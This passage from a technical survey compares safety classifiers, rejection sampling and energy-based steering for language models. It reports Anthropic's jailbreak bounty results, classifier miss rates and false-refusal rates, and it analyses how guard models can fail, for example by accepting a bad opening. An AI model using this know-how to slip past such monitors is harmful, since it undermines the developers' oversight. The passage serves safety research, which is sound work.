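The last policy, exact rejection sampling under a hard ban, does well on the ordinary question but very badly on the manipulative prompt. Safe drafts almost never appear for that prompt, so the policy keeps sampling, and each new draft is another chance for the classifier to miss unsafe text. The other policies are safer because they can always return a fixed refusal, even if the base model would rarely write one.

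A developer can also build a refusal into the target distribution by adding it to the possible answers with a weight, here 0.1. To sample from this distribution, the program returns the refusal with probability 1/11 in each round and otherwise tests a new draft. It refuses 15% of the time on the ordinary question and 90% of the time on the manipulative prompt. Unsafe answers to the manipulative prompt fall from 90.9% to 9.0%.

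### Blocking classifiers in use

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published two papers on its blocking classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its developers write a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use language models to generate training examples from it. The forbidden content concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

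The answer classifier is a language model that outputs a single score after every token. The program stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. In training, every unfinished text gets the label of the complete text it came from, as in FUDGE. The classifier therefore resembles the value functions used for steering, but the program uses it to end the answer, not to choose the next token.

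In the first test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for payments of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a usable product.

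A later version had smaller classifiers, a larger list of permitted content and rules limited to chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from 86% without the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Human attackers had not targeted the improved classifiers, so the paper doesn't show that one system was both practical and resistant to determined attackers.

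In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with one classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. They then reduced the computation by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the small classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then averages the two classifiers' logits with nearly equal weights.

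The table shows Anthropic's results. A serious flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the pair | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
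| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system added 23.7% to computation, as the 2025 version did, the last system would add less than 1%.

The evidence that robustness improved is weaker. One flaw in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 28 per million, higher than the 18.7 per million measured for the first system. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed between tests. Nobody found an attack on the final system that got all eight answers at half the detail of an unprotected model. Specialists outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the previous system that worked across most questions.

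The paper contrasts the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The table gives a fairer comparison, where the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050% and the two intermediate systems had slightly lower rates than the final one. These figures count all refusals, including any that were justified, so they aren't false refusal rates.

The probe's training shows why a classifier built for blocking may be unsuitable for steering. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. If every token carries the label of the whole exchange, the ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. That score is right for steering, which needs the probability of a bad ending, but too high for blocking, because the text so far is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by the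 exponential of the averaged logit. A position with an averaged logit of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. This trains the probe to detect harm that has already appeared, so its score no longer estimates h(x).

Neither paper describes a deployed safeguard that samples answers in proportion to p · exp(−λE). Cunningham and colleagues list using classifier signals during sampling as future work. They report that OpenAI also uses two stages, a fast topic filter followed by a classifier that needs more compute. Companies may use methods they haven't published, but the safeguards documented here are blocking classifiers. Energies affect products indirectly through reward training with a KL penalty, which has the same target distribution.

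### A safety classifier inside decoding

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a method between blocking and steering. The language model writes one claim, roughly a sentence, at a time. The program treats a claim as finished when a full stop, a new line or a similar token becomes likely enough. A guard model then scores the text so far, and the program deletes the latest claim and draws a new one unless the score for "safe" exceeds the score for every kind of harm by a set margin. If the scores are 0.7 for "safe" and 0.3 for "violence", the difference is 0.4, so the program would replace the claim if the required margin were 0.5. When the program gets stuck, it perturbs the language model's stored internal states to produce more varied claims.

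In tests with Llama models and prompts optimised to defeat them, the method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guard model reused its earlier computations. Best-of-n with ten drafts took over 40 seconds and had a higher average risk. But the risk was the guard model's own estimate, with no independent check that the text was safe.

Kang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee. If the average risk score on 300 calibration answers is 0.05, their formula puts the average for new answers below 0.09 with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to the guard model's scores on prompts like those used for calibration. They acknowledge that new kinds of request or an unreliable classifier could make the method unsafe.

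They also assert, wrongly, that the method samples exactly from the base model conditional on safety. The program redraws only the latest claim, which causes the same distortion as token masking. Redrawing until a claim passes divides each acceptable claim's probability by the pass rate at that point, and the proof does not account for this.

Redrawing only the latest claim also makes some mistakes irreversible. If the first sentence is an instruction to fetch a can of petrol and the guard model passes it, the program can redraw the next sentence any number of times but never returns to the first. The theorem assumes that at least one safe answer exists, but the program cannot reach a safe answer that begins differently once it has accepted a bad opening.

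### An energy function that corrects a reward model

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, use an energy function for a different purpose. Their energy measures how well a score fits an answer. The reward model turns an answer into an embedding e, a vector that summarises the prompt and answer, and then into a score r. A small added network gives an energy E(e, r) to each possible pair, which defines a distribution over scores:

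p(r | e) = exp(−E(e, r)) / Z(e)

The corrected score is the r with the lowest energy. Their paper uses the opposite sign and looks for a maximum.

To train the network, the researchers took pairs of answers that people had compared and removed the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the recorded preference, about a quarter of the total. They treated the reward model's scores for the remaining answers as examples of correct scores. Since these scores could still be wrong, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to each, which produced the noisy positives. They also drew 768 negatives around each original score, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For an original score of 1.5, a noisy positive usually lies between 0.4 and 2.6, and a negative between −2 and 5.

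The loss is a ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation. With r₀ as the noisy positive, r₁ to r₇₆₈ as the negatives, and n(r) as the density from which the negatives came, it is

L = −log( w₀ / (w₀ + w₁ + … + w₇₆₈) ), where w_m = exp(−E(e, r_m)) / n(r_m)

Dividing by n(r) corrects for negatives being most common near the original score. Lochab and Zhang chose this loss because training with an estimate of Z(e) had been unstable or less accurate.

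To correct a new answer's score, the program starts from the reward model's score if that is between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random point in that range. It then takes up to 50 gradient steps towards lower energy.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50 on pairs of answers. The best-of-n rows show how often the model ranks the best of several given answers first.

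| Test | Reward model | With the energy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Model Benchmark, harmlessness, pairs | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| Reward Model Benchmark, harmlessness, best-of-n | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| Reward Model Benchmark, helpfulness, pairs | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Reward Model Benchmark, helpfulness, best-of-n | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 31.0 | 35.5 |
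| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The correction improved seven of the eight results. It also beat ensembles of three reward models on harmlessness, where the best ensemble scored 53.5 on pairs. Scoring the RewardBench test set took 42.5 seconds with the correction, compared with 21.9 for the reward model alone and 64.6 for an ensemble. However, the reward model in these tests had only 44 million parameters, and its safety score on RewardBench was still worse than guessing after the correction.

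The experiment shows, as HARVE did, that a small addition can improve a reward model's rankings without retraining it, but the reason is less clear. The reward model computes its score from the same embedding, and the added noise is equally likely to raise or lower that score. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the lowest-energy score for an embedding would therefore be the original score, and the correction would change nothing. The gains must come from imperfect fitting, which can smooth out odd scores, or from the random restart used for extreme scores. Lochab and Zhang attribute the gains to modelling uncertainty, but the method returns only the lowest-energy score and discards the rest of the distribution.

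They also used the corrected scores to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and measured true quality with a larger reward model. Quality peaked higher than with the other methods, and over-optimisation began later but still occurred.

They didn't use the corrected scores to constrain answers during generation. A developer could set E(y) to the negative of the corrected score. But as with HARVE, higher accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show which mistakes a sampler would find. Each draft would also take about twice as long to score. The scores still come from preferences, so they don't provide a fixed threshold for refusal.

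### Why the evidence does not give a ranking

Few experiments compare these approaches using the same data, base model and amount of computation. The study by Einbinder and colleagues comes closest. Its value filter roughly matched or outperformed three methods that used the same value estimates and took about as long to run.

Their test with noisy values, in which the filter usually did better, provides little evidence about energy-based steering. It used the reweighting method at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. Values lie between 0 and 1, so at this setting the method changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most a factor of 1.22. Even without noise, the method produced 79.5% safe answers on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, compared with 93.5% for the filter and 76% for the base model.

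In theory, either method can be more robust to errors in the values, depending on which values occur in practice. If no value is wrong by more than η, reweighting has a total variation error of at most tanh(λη/2) at one step. For η = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 at λ = 0.2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. The filter makes no error if every token's value is further than η from the threshold, but its output can be completely wrong if all the values are very close to the threshold.

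*Safety Reconstructed* compares two ways of scoring a text with the same trained network. The first, LLaDA-Guard's, takes the difference between the text's log-probabilities under the labels "unsafe" and "safe", which amounts to a difference between two energies. The second has the network predict the label directly. The first method's F1 score was on average 4.1 points higher across five datasets. But the researchers had trained the network only for the first method, so a network trained to predict labels might have done better. The first method also needs six scoring passes with the standard settings.

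The same paper shows that the best classifier for blocking may not make the best energy function. Blocking requires reliable scores only near the cut-off, whereas reweighting uses the whole scale. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranked unsafe texts better on average than LLaDA-Guard but was less well calibrated. Across 13 guard models, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.088 to 0.258.

Results from separate papers are even harder to compare. Anthropic tested large commercial models against paid attackers who knew how the defence worked, while Kang and colleagues tested small open models against attacks prepared in advance. Jiang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, while Anthropic measured how much forbidden detail an answer contained. Refusal rates also differ because Anthropic's 0.05% comes from ordinary traffic, whereas the rates for Energy Landscape Steering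 come from questions chosen to look suspicious. A fair test would compare a blocking program, best-of-n and a reweighting sampler using the same scorer, base model and computing budget, and have people judge the answers.

### Choosing between them

For rare requests that could cause severe harm, a blocking classifier is the best choice. A refusal does little harm compared with a dangerous answer, and the system can still refuse when every draft is bad. Anthropic's results suggest that blocking can take little enough compute to run on all traffic. The classifier can still miss violations, so a developer should limit how many times the program generates a new draft after a block.

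Blocking is less useful when the output goes to another program, because software that requires valid JSON can't use a refusal. A program can check exactly whether JSON is valid, so a hard ban is safe to use as an energy, and the main question is how much computation sampling takes. Rejection sampling is simple and exact, and it is practical if at least a tenth of drafts comply. If only one in a thousand does, token-by-token steering or training the model will need far less computation.

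Soft energies suit faults that vary in degree. The insecticide answer lacks one sentence about protective clothing, and blocking it would also withhold the useful part. Reweighting a few drafts, or choosing the best of them, makes a more careful version more likely to reach the user. The scorer needs testing on this kind of fault first, because two of the reward models in RewardHackBench usually preferred answers that left out a caveat.

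Training saves computation when many requests share such a preference and it rarely changes, but decoding methods are more convenient when the rules change often. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding methods need no retraining and usually work with many models. If a model is available only as a service, a developer may be limited to choosing among complete drafts.

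A classifier that judges each answer separately can't enforce how often a feature appears across many answers, and neither can best-of-n sampling. Enforcing such a rate requires an energy function whose strength is fitted to the target rate, as in Khalifa and colleagues' work on biographies.

A developer can also combine the methods, for example by training the model on preferences, picking the best of a few drafts and blocking that draft if it fails a safety check. The check should use different information from the score that picked the draft. If one network does both jobs, an unsafe draft that it wrongly rates as the best will also pass the check. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, and that the first pair's scores were less correlated.
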